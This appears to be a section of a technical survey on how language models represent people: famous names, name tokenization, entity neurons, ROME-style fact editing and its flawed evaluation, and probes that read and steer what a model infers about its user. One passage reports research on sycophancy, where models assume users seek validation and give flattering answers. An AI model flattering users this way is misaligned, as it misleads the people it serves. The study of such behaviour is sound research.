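In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three models on 995 of the people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognized between 93 and 99 percent of them from the name alone, which leaves little to measure among the most famous people.

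### People who share a name

A model can recognize a name without identifying the right person. The basketball player Michael Jordan shares his name with a prominent machine-learning researcher and many people nobody has written about, so the facts a model adds at the last token of the name may be about the wrong person. An earlier study by Li found that the uniqueness of a researcher's name helps explain whether models recognize them.

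Wang and Song tested how language models handle ordinary people with famous names. They wrote short texts about such people and asked the models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text. They also ran the same texts with other names, including invented ones, for comparison. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's biography, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, Canada. In the main test, none of the three models gave the celebrity's details for these texts.

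Other texts gave only uninformative details, such as that the person had joined a choir. The right label was then "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna was 17 percentage points more likely to give the celebrity's occupation when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. The difference was 15 points for age and 7 for country. Of these labels, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so they would have passed a check against an encyclopedia even though they described someone other than the person in the text. Adding a sentence warning that the person might only share a name with a public figure removed the effect.

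A famous name also affected the models' judgments of applicants whose profiles contained little besides their hobbies, raising their leadership rating by 0.22 points out of ten in GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can thus have accurate information about one person and apply it to another, and it is most likely to do so when the text contains no other useful information.

### Names that models split up

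Before the first layer, the tokenizer may keep *Emily* as a single token but split *Emilee* into "Emi" and "lee". When a name is split, attention in the early layers has to combine the pieces at the name's last token before the model can use the name as a whole.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 models. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. Among about 7,500 of the more common names, 47 percent of those associated with white people and 18 percent of those associated with Black people were a single token in at least one vocabulary. The figures were 50 percent for men's names and 26 percent for women's. Differences by race and gender remained after the researchers accounted for the names' length and frequency in the register.

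Nayeem and Rafiei then compared single-token names with similar names that models split into two or three pieces, matching each pair for frequency, length and demographic associations. In prompts about hiring, lending, fellowships and medical assessments, the two kinds of name produced systematically different activations, and changing the activations along the measured directions altered the models' later choices. The number of tokens may not be the cause, since nobody knows how often each name appeared in the training data. They tested judgments about people rather than recall, so they left open whether a model recalls less about someone with a split name than about an equally well-documented person with a single-token name.

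## Testing whether stored knowledge belongs to one person

When a model processes Barack Obama's name, its early layers add facts about him to the vector at the last token of his name. Those facts might depend on something specific to Obama, or on general features he shares with many other people, such as being an American politician. Researchers can test this by changing part of the model and comparing its answers about Obama with its answers about others. Some look for a neuron that responds to one person, then suppress or activate it. Others rewrite one fact about a person in the weights and check what else changes.

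### Finding a neuron for Barack Obama

Yona and colleagues searched for entity cells in seven models with seven or eight billion parameters, and got their clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B. They chose 200 popular subjects, of which 48 were people, 82 were places and most of the rest were films and television series. For each subject they wrote prompts that kept the name and varied the question, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. A neuron that marks Trump himself, rather than only helping with a fact such as his birthplace, should respond to all of these prompts and not just some of them.

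Some neurons are highly active on almost any text. To correct for this, the researchers ran 399 general prompts and calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation. (The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean.) They converted each activation a on a prompt about Trump to

z = (a − μ) / σ

and gave each neuron a stability score for Trump:

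S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Suppose one neuron has z values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Obama, and another has 2 and 20. Both average 11, but the first scores 121/1 = 121 and the second scores 121/9, or about 13. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell. Obama's was neuron 10941 in layer 2. The search covered all 28 layers, but 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six.

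Only the interventions test whether a neuron is specific to Obama. A high score doesn't show this, because the formula doesn't compare him with anyone else, so a neuron for American presidents in general could also score well.

### Suppressing and activating the neuron

The researchers tested whether the model relies on a candidate cell by multiplying the cell's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the unmodified model's score and the low end is based on names the model doesn't know. When the factor for Obama's cell reached −3, recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996 and the model could still write fluently. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this test, including 26 of the 48 for people. Abraham Lincoln's cell passed, but George Washington's and Mark Twain's did not.

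A factor of −3 reverses the neuron's contribution and triples it, rather than just removing it. This might block facts that the model could have recalled without the neuron. The test therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall about Obama, but it doesn't quite show that recall depends on the neuron.

In the second intervention, the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then activated Obama's cell at that position. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens. Nothing in the prompt identifies Obama, so any information about him must come from the intervention.

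When shown the real name, the model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about subjects whose cells had passed the first test. Activating the right cell recovered 63.3 percent of those 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8 percent, as did activating a different subject's cell, so it is unlikely that just any strong intervention at X would bring out the answer. Activating one neuron worked for 41 of 79 subjects, and adding more neurons raised this only to 42.

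Leaving out the other 153 questions is reasonable, since no intervention can recover an answer that the model doesn't know. A bigger concern is that the researchers tried nine intervention strengths, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each subject. A single fixed strength would probably have recovered fewer answers.

### A neuron for the person or for the name

Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 subjects kept the same neuron.

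But in the full list of cells, Helen of Troy shares a candidate neuron with the city of Troy, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, where the researchers measured activations, so these neurons may be tracking the word instead of the person or place.

The list of people also includes David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter. The cells for all five passed the suppression test, although millions of people have these names. A cell for "Paul" belongs to one person only if the model associates the name with one particular Paul. Michelle Obama would likewise have been a harder control than Trump, because her name ends in the same word as her husband's.

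Results were much weaker in models from other developers:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression (of 200) | Of those, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also reduced recall about the control subject. Different forms of a name led to the same cell in only 30 to 50 percent of attempts in these four models. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. Their search favors single neurons, so it could also miss a person whom a model represents with many neurons together. Because all 200 subjects were popular, the study can't show whether less famous people, such as a town councillor, have entity cells in any model.

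### Rewriting one fact

An entity cell gives access to many facts about a person at once, while model editing aims to change one fact and leave the others alone. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To decide where to edit, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

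1. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely.
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored vector carried information used to predict it. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the correct answer had an average probability of 27 percent in the normal run and 8.5 percent with noise. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs from ten neighboring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In some cases the important token came earlier in the name, such as "Madame" for the French noblewoman Madame de Montesson.

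ROME therefore edits an MLP, which it treats as a store of keys and values (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The MLP's output is the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … over its neurons, where n₁, n₂, … are their activations. The key, k, is the list of these activations at the end of a person's name. If W is the matrix with columns w₁, w₂, …, the output is Wk, which is the value for that key.

Suppose a model's training data ended in 2022, when the footballer Lionel Messi worked for Paris Saint-Germain. Someone now wants to change his employer to Inter Miami, the American club he joined in 2023. ROME first finds Messi's key by running short random texts that end in his name and averaging the activations. It then searches for a new value v that makes the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami". A penalty keeps the predictions after "Lionel Messi is a" close to what they were,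 so that he remains a footballer. Finally, ROME replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

The matrix C summarizes the keys that the MLP computes on a large sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to patterns that many keys share, so the update relies on what is unusual about Messi's key. uᵀk is a single number, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of u and k. The update is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. It leaves a recognizable trace in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

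The formula also shows how an edit can affect other people. If q is someone else's key, the new output for that person is

W′q = Wq + (uᵀq / uᵀk)(v − Wk)

For Messi himself, q equals k, so the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly v. For Kylian Mbappé, his teammate in Paris, the fraction might be 0.05, and Mbappé's output would then change a twentieth as much as Messi's. The more two people's keys overlap, the more likely an edit to one is to change answers about the other.

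### Testing the edit

Meng and colleagues built a collection of test cases called CounterFact to check edits in three ways. For Messi, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Prompt | Answer before | Desired answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Lionel Messi plays for | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
| Paraphrase | The club that employs Lionel Messi is | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
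| Neighbor | Kylian Mbappé plays for | Paris Saint-Germain | Paris Saint-Germain |

Neighbors are subjects for whom the original fact is also true, so they are more demanding controls than random subjects. Each score is the percentage of prompts on which the model rates the desired answer as more likely than the alternative. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 for efficacy, 96.4 for paraphrases and 75.4 for neighbors. The unedited model scored 78.1 for neighbors, so the edits did little damage to facts about them. Ordinary further training on the new fact also scored 100 for efficacy, but only 40.4 for neighbors. Using it to change Messi's club to Miami would also have made the model place many of his teammates there.

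In one test, the researchers used the ROME editing method to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a language model. The edited model wrote that Curie had worked with other physicians and invented the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. That answer was wrong, but the test only requires that the edit not change it. When the researchers used another editing method, MEND, the model placed Millikan in medicine too.

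*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that earlier editing methods based on causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated knowledge when applied to a different set of facts. It reports better results from selecting individual neurons to edit instead of a whole layer.

### Why the scores are too high

CounterFact's scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so the model can pass without writing the new answer. Other common tests use teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester adds the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in one pass. Even if the model gets the first token wrong, its prediction of the second is based on the correct first token.

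Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, then had the edited model write its answers unaided. On average, it answered 38.5 percent correctly, compared with about 96 percent under the usual tests. In Llama-3-8b, 95.4 percent of ROME's edits succeeded when the testers cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, but only 47.8 percent did when the answer ran until the model ended it. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. The edit did change the fact, so the 47.8 percent figure partly reflects damage to the model's writing.

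The damage accumulates with successive edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate was 0.1 percent in each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and those models correctly answered almost none of the unrelated questions either. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers and can make many edits at once, did best when it made all 1,000 in a single batch, but even then fewer than 30 percent succeeded.

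*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer methods on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. It compared how often the model wrote the new answer with how often it picked that answer in a multiple-choice question that also offered the old one.

| Method | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
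| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model often wrote one answer and chose another, which fails the coherence requirement for beliefs. AlphaEdit, which limits its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge intact, did much better, but the model's scores on general tests fell as edits accumulated. Its edits were also hard to reverse. When Gu and colleagues changed facts to false answers and then back, the model chose the restored answers only 56.8 percent of the time.

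### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and then tried editing it at nine layers. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best at layers where the tracing effect is strong.

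The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1 percent. This is partly because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the model stored the original fact.

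Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, and that changing one layer can override what the others contribute. This would be consistent with the backup routes that Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found in newer models. Hase and colleagues still think that tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model runs, but they treat where to intervene as a different question.

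Later studies have had mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, but found that the layer with the strongest effect in Qwen3 moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. But in models that take speech as input, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific where the tracing effect was larger.

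How well tracing predicts where editing will succeed may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other methods of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream.

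Wang and Veitch (2025) raise a problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that also affects the entity-cell experiments. They tried to make a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple intervention worked on heads selected by a probe and did little on random ones, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special. But when they searched for the best possible intervention at each location, random heads often worked just as well.

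The wrong-cell control for Obama resembles the simple intervention, so it doesn't rule out that some other neuron, at the right strength, could also bring out facts about him. There are fewer ways for this to happen with a single neuron, though, because it always adds the same vector and only its strength can change, whereas Wang and Veitch could choose which vector to add.

### Facts that should change together

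If Messi works for Inter Miami, he plays in an American league and probably lives in the United States. Editing his employer in a language model should change these facts too, but not his birthplace. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits have such effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model could answer correctly beforehand.

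Edits to a fact about a person carried over to other names for that person at least 86.8 percent of the time in every setting. For example, an edit to the siblings of the musician Prince should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson". Edits carried over less reliably to descriptions of the person. The same edit should change the answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, but with ROME in GPT-2, the average success rate on this kind of question was only 37.7 percent. The model may identify the founder as Prince only after the edited layer, or without ever producing the key that the edit depends on.

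Edits to facts about famous people carried through to their logical consequences even less often. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as that brother's sibling. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered such questions correctly 53.8 percent of the time for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Popular subjects have many more related facts in the training data, so an edit has more to contradict. ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change which landmark the model names for Seattle.

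Facts that should have stayed the same often changed. After a ROME edit to a popular subject in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, only 20.6 percent of the other facts about that subject stayed the same. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, 78 percent stayed the same, and the model also drew more of the right conclusions. The model can therefore work out many consequences of a fact it reads, even though editing the fact into its weights doesn't produce them.

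### One person or a set of facts

These experiments answer the first two of the five questions well. Activating Obama's cell makes the model name his wife in response to a prompt that mentions only "X", so the cell gives access to information that the prompt doesn't. Suppressing the cell and editing the weights both change the model's answers, so the model uses what these methods alter.

The evidence on specificity is less clear. The model still recalled facts about Trump when Obama's cell was suppressed, and it kept its original answers for most neighboring subjects after ROME edits, but some cells seem to be tied to a word that several people or places share. Results for different cues are good for spellings and aliases but poor for descriptions. None of the tests can answer the fifth question, about the connection to an actual person, because the Norse god Thor has an entity cell that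 passed the suppression test, and ROME can write a false employer for Messi as easily as a true one.

The evidence fits a set of facts that share a key better than it fits a unified model of a person. Messi's key in ROME comes from his name and contains nothing about employers or birthplaces. Every fact the edited layer supplies about him depends on that key, so the new value has to change one fact while preserving all the others. This may be why edits lose so many other facts about a subject. The shared key also means that two edits to Messi in one batch can conflict, because W′k cannot equal two different values. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites MEMIT-Merge, which tries to resolve such conflicts, and ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts.

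If a language model had a unified representation of Messi, changing his club would also change his league and probably his country. Edits fail to do this, but that is not conclusive, because an edit changes one fact without supplying the many related facts that training would have included. A model trained on thousands of articles about Messi in Miami would probably get his league right too. But it could do so by learning each fact separately, and none of these experiments shows that it does more than that.

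## Reading and changing what a model infers about its user

For an unknown user such as the nurse in Leeds, researchers work on the activations that her conversation produces, because they have no entity cell to suppress and no stored fact to edit. They test whether a probe can recover properties such as age or income from these activations, and whether changing the activations makes the model reply as if to a different kind of user.

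### The first probes for user attributes

In 2024 Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues at Harvard University trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations are rarely labeled with these attributes, so the team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg 2026), a reanalysis of these and other probes.

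The team trained two kinds of probe. The reading probes used activations from a sentence added after the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The control probes used activations from the end of the user's message. Depending on the attribute, the reading probes were right for 94 to 98 percent of held-out conversations and the control probes for 91 to 96 percent.

A linear probe has a list of weights w for each class, such as "female" or "older adult". Because w is as long as the activation vector h, it also gives a direction in which to push the activations. To steer the model, the team added a multiple of a control probe's w to h at several layers. They also built a prototype dashboard that showed users what the model inferred about them and let them change it.

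In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how the conversation affects a model's activations and how those activations affect its reply, using several open-weight models. To measure the first effect, they deleted single words from the user's messages and recorded how the probe's reading changed. To test the second, they changed the activations while the models answered 120 requests, and found the same effects on the replies as when the prompt explicitly stated the user's attributes. As they gradually shifted the activations along the socioeconomic direction, the prices of the items the model suggested also changed gradually.

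They also ran their probes on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender. Without further training, the probes identified gender correctly 89.5 percent of the time. But the team had to drop non-binary users from the study, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A language model that plays a user with a given attribute tends to fall back on stereotypes, and a probe trained on its output may learn them.

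### Stereotypes against stated facts

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each simulated user's introduction either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or revealed none. In the next six rounds, the user asked for advice about neutral things, such as bread, or about things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

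The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" class. They also recorded which group the model rated the most probable ending of "I think the race of this user is". They then asked the models direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from the user's culture.

In conversations with Google's Gemma 2 9B where users had not stated their race, the probe classified them as Asian 7.4 percent of the time when they mentioned only neutral things and 98.8 percent of the time when they mentioned stereotypically Asian things. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0 to 24.6 percent. Yet when asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2 percent of the time. Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a festival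 story that included Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an attribute reduced the effect but did not always remove it. When users introduced themselves as white and then mentioned things associated with another group, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Llama retained stated facts best, but its probes still gave users the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations.

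Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct these errors by steering. Pushing the activations towards the stated group worked well. By the end of the conversation, that group was the most probable ending in more than 77 percent of cases, and in all cases for many groups. When the push was too strong, the answer consisted only of the group's name. For users who had stated no group, the researchers pushed towards "no information", but the answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

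Smaller cues than a favorite food may also matter. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared requests with and without a word about price and found that such words changed the model's inference about the user's socioeconomic status in 27 percent of pairs. Luxury words such as "five-star" did so in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. With so few pairs, this evidence is only suggestive.

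Models also infer from the conversation what a user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs’ assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models put their assumptions about users into words. On questions that invite flattery, such as whether the user was in the wrong in a dispute, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". The researchers also present evidence that such assumptions help cause flattering answers. Asking a model directly can therefore be informative, even though it revealed almost nothing about race in the stereotype experiments.

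### Beliefs that show in the answers

A probe for what a model infers about its user should be trained on the model's inferences, which can differ from the user's true attributes. If a model takes a male user for a woman, for example, the probe should read "female". In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore use what they call a revealed belief as the training target. They add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driver's license. If the model gives the address of an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone who lives in Japan. A second language model judges what each of several answers assumes about the user, and the revealed belief is the average of these judgments.

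The researchers used this method to train a decoder for each of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote hidden instructions that revealed one attribute of the user, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and paired them with requests where that attribute mattered. They kept only the pairs where the instructions made the model's answer reveal the attribute more strongly. This check matters because Llama assumes by default that users live in the United States, so its answers can reflect that attribute even without the instructions.

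The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a plain-English question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", along with activations from the user's message. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the decoder's answers match the revealed beliefs. The decoder never receives the hidden instructions, but they come before the user's message, so attention can carry the attribute into that message's activations.

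A harder test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. For the smaller Llama, the decoder gave the participant's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the participants' actual genders. For the larger Llama, the decoder gave the correct gender 47 percent of the time, while the model answered correctly 26 percent of the time when asked an open question and 6 percent when asked a multiple-choice one.

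The 73 percent figure is based on narrow evidence. A follow-up question can introduce its own bias. When the researchers asked for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two questions that worked, which asked for an encyclopedia entry about the user and for the user's obituary. These worked only for gender and only in the smaller model. The researchers then kept only the conversations in which both questions gave the same result, which probably removed many of the difficult ones.

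Choi and colleagues also used the decoder to steer the model. They changed the activations in 20 small steps to move the decoder's answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and put the changed activations back into the model. One version of the decoder read a single middle layer, and another read every layer. The two versions identified user attributes about equally well. Steering with the single-layer version changed the decoder's answers but had much less effect on the model's behavior. Steering with the all-layer version usually changed both.

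In a separate test, the researchers traced which neurons made the model treat a user as coming from France, India or South Korea, and selected 8 to 26 for each country. Increasing these neurons' activity made the model more likely to assume the user came from that country, and the decoder's answers tracked this shift fairly closely. This is better evidence than steering with the decoder itself, because the researchers found the neurons without using the decoder and had not trained the decoder on such changes.

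### Belief Self-Distillation step by step

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, by Holmov and colleagues, trains a short vector to carry a model's inferences about a user from one run of the model to another. Suppose the conversation is the nurse's message and the attribute is education, with two values, school and university.

1. The researchers add a multiple-choice question about her education to the conversation and record the probability that the model gives to each option. They repeat this with other wordings and orders of the options, then average. The result is b, the model's belief.
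2. They run the model on the conversation alone and take the vector h at the last token in one chosen layer. A matrix A, the read map, shortens it from 4,096 numbers to 128: v = Ah.
3. They run a second copy of the model on the multiple-choice question alone. A matrix B, the write map, expands v to full length again and adds it to the second copy's vector g at the same layer: g′ = g + Bv.
4. They compare the second copy's answer probabilities, b̂, with b. Training adjusts A and B to bring the two closer, and leaves the model's own weights alone.

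The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(b‖b̂) = Σ b(x) log [b(x) / b̂(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. If the model gives "university" a probability of 0.8 after reading the nurse's message, and the second copy gives it 0.5 because it has no information, the divergence is 0.28 bits. If adding Bv raises the second copy's figure to 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.04 bits, and at 0.8 it reaches zero. The second copy never receives her message, so whatever brings its answer closer to b in her particular case has to come through the 128 numbers in v.

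The researchers defined 13 attributes and trained A and B on 50,000 conversations, some of them real chats and others prompts written to provoke bad behavior. The method is meant to read the model's belief about the user, even if that belief is false. Llama-3.1-8B chose "university" for 94 percent of conversations. If one of those users left school at 16, the method should still read "university". This standard differs from Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement, which compares a state with the facts.

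The vectors for different users are also very similar. By the paper's estimate, only about 20 percent of v is specific to the user, and the rest is a default. The probes decode this default as a male, European, middle-income and apolitical user, though without much confidence.

The researchers tested reading by training probes to predict the model's beliefs from v. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, gives every class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.67 on v, 0.70 on the full vector h and 0.32 on random vectors, so compressing h into v lost little.

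To test steering, they subtracted the average v for one value of an attribute from the average for another, and added the difference to the model's activations through B. The next table compares how often this difference and two other vectors of the same length changed the model's multiple-choice answer to the intended value.

| Vector added | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
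| Difference in v, through B | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Difference in raw activations | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Random vector | 13% | 27% | 15% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method because B was trained to change answers to the kind of multiple-choice questions used in the test, while the raw activations had no such training. The paper also gives free-text examples, such as travel advice that shifted towards cheaper options when the researchers lowered the user's inferred income, but it does not report how often such changes occurred.

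Steering also affected attributes that the researchers had not targeted. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers about the other 12 attributes changed 37 percent of the time on average. Some of this may be reasonable, since someone who learns that a user went to university might also raise their guess about the user's income. But the directions for four of the attributes, including trust in AI and interaction style, were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical). The model may have one broad impression of the user that covers all four. A 37 percent side effect is large by Harding's control condition, which requires other properties to stay fixed.

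The paper also reports that a model's inference about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

The researchers compared natural conversations with artificial ones in which the user states an attribute, as in "Hi! I don't have much money." Probes trained on the stated attributes scored 0.99 on similar examples from Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above chance (0.34). Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that type and 0.72 on artificial ones. The researchers conclude that stated and inferred attributes may produce different representations.

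The design of the test explains some of the drop. Each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings, which appeared in both training and testing, followed by different requests. A probe could score 0.99 by recognizing the phrasing. The labels also differed, recording what the user stated in one case and what the model answered in the other.

### How much the words give away

A probe that scores well by recognizing a phrasing shows why a text floor is needed. In the reanalysis, Garg reads each probe score R against two reference points. The floor F is the text floor, measured with a set of ordinary classifiers. The ceiling C is the best score that anyone could reach using the full input. The difference, C − F, is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

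U = (R − F) / (C − F)

A probe at the ceiling gets 1, one at the floor gets 0, and one below the floor gets a negative score.

Gurnee and Tegmark's location probes show how much this can change the interpretation. For places around the world, short strings of letters from the names explained 61 percent of the variation in location, and the probe on the largest Llama-2 model explained 91 percent. With the ceiling set to 1, U is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77, so the model adds a great deal. For New York City, the letters explained 33 percent and the probe 36 percent, so U is 0.04. Names there often include a borough or a number, which could account for nearly all of the probe's success.

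Garg trained classifiers on the same role-played conversations as the 2024 user probes. The classifiers used no language model, only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, giving rarer ones more weight.

| Attribute | Text floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

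For gender, U is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 for the reading probe and about −0.1 for the control probe. Because the floor is already 0.92, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes U by 0.125, so Garg compares the accuracies directly. Every reading probe's accuracy is within the margin of error of the floor, and every control probe's accuracy is below it.

The floor was just as high, at 0.91 to 0.98, when the classifiers used only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested them on those from Llama-2-Chat, the floor dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90. The classifiers therefore relied partly on the style of the model that played the user.

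This undermines the argument that the probes' high accuracy shows Llama-2-Chat has an internal user model. As Garg points out, it does not show that the model lacks one, because probes on these conversations could hardly have beaten predictions made from the words alone, whatever the activations contained. Testing for a user model requires conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

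Such conversations bring a different difficulty, because headroom can disappear in two ways. The floor for the nurse's occupation rises to the ceiling if she writes "I'm a nurse", and the ceiling for her age falls to the floor if nothing in her message depends on it. A probe has nothing to add in either case, but its raw score is low only in the second. The decoder's 61 percent on gender in PRISM is well below the 2024 probes' 94 percent, but real conversations may contain so little information about gender that 61 percent is close to the ceiling, which nobody has measured.

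The objection applies to some of the other studies more than others. The probes in the stereotype experiments were perfectly accurate on the introductions they were trained on, but that means little because the introductions stated the answer. However, none of those introductions mentioned miso soup, so a word-count classifier trained on them would not have learned to link the soup to a group. The jump from 7.4 to 98.8 percent therefore probably depends on associations that Gemma learned in training. It may still overstate what the model infers unprompted, because the researchers took the activations after adding "I think the race of this user is", which could itself have led the model to work out an answer.

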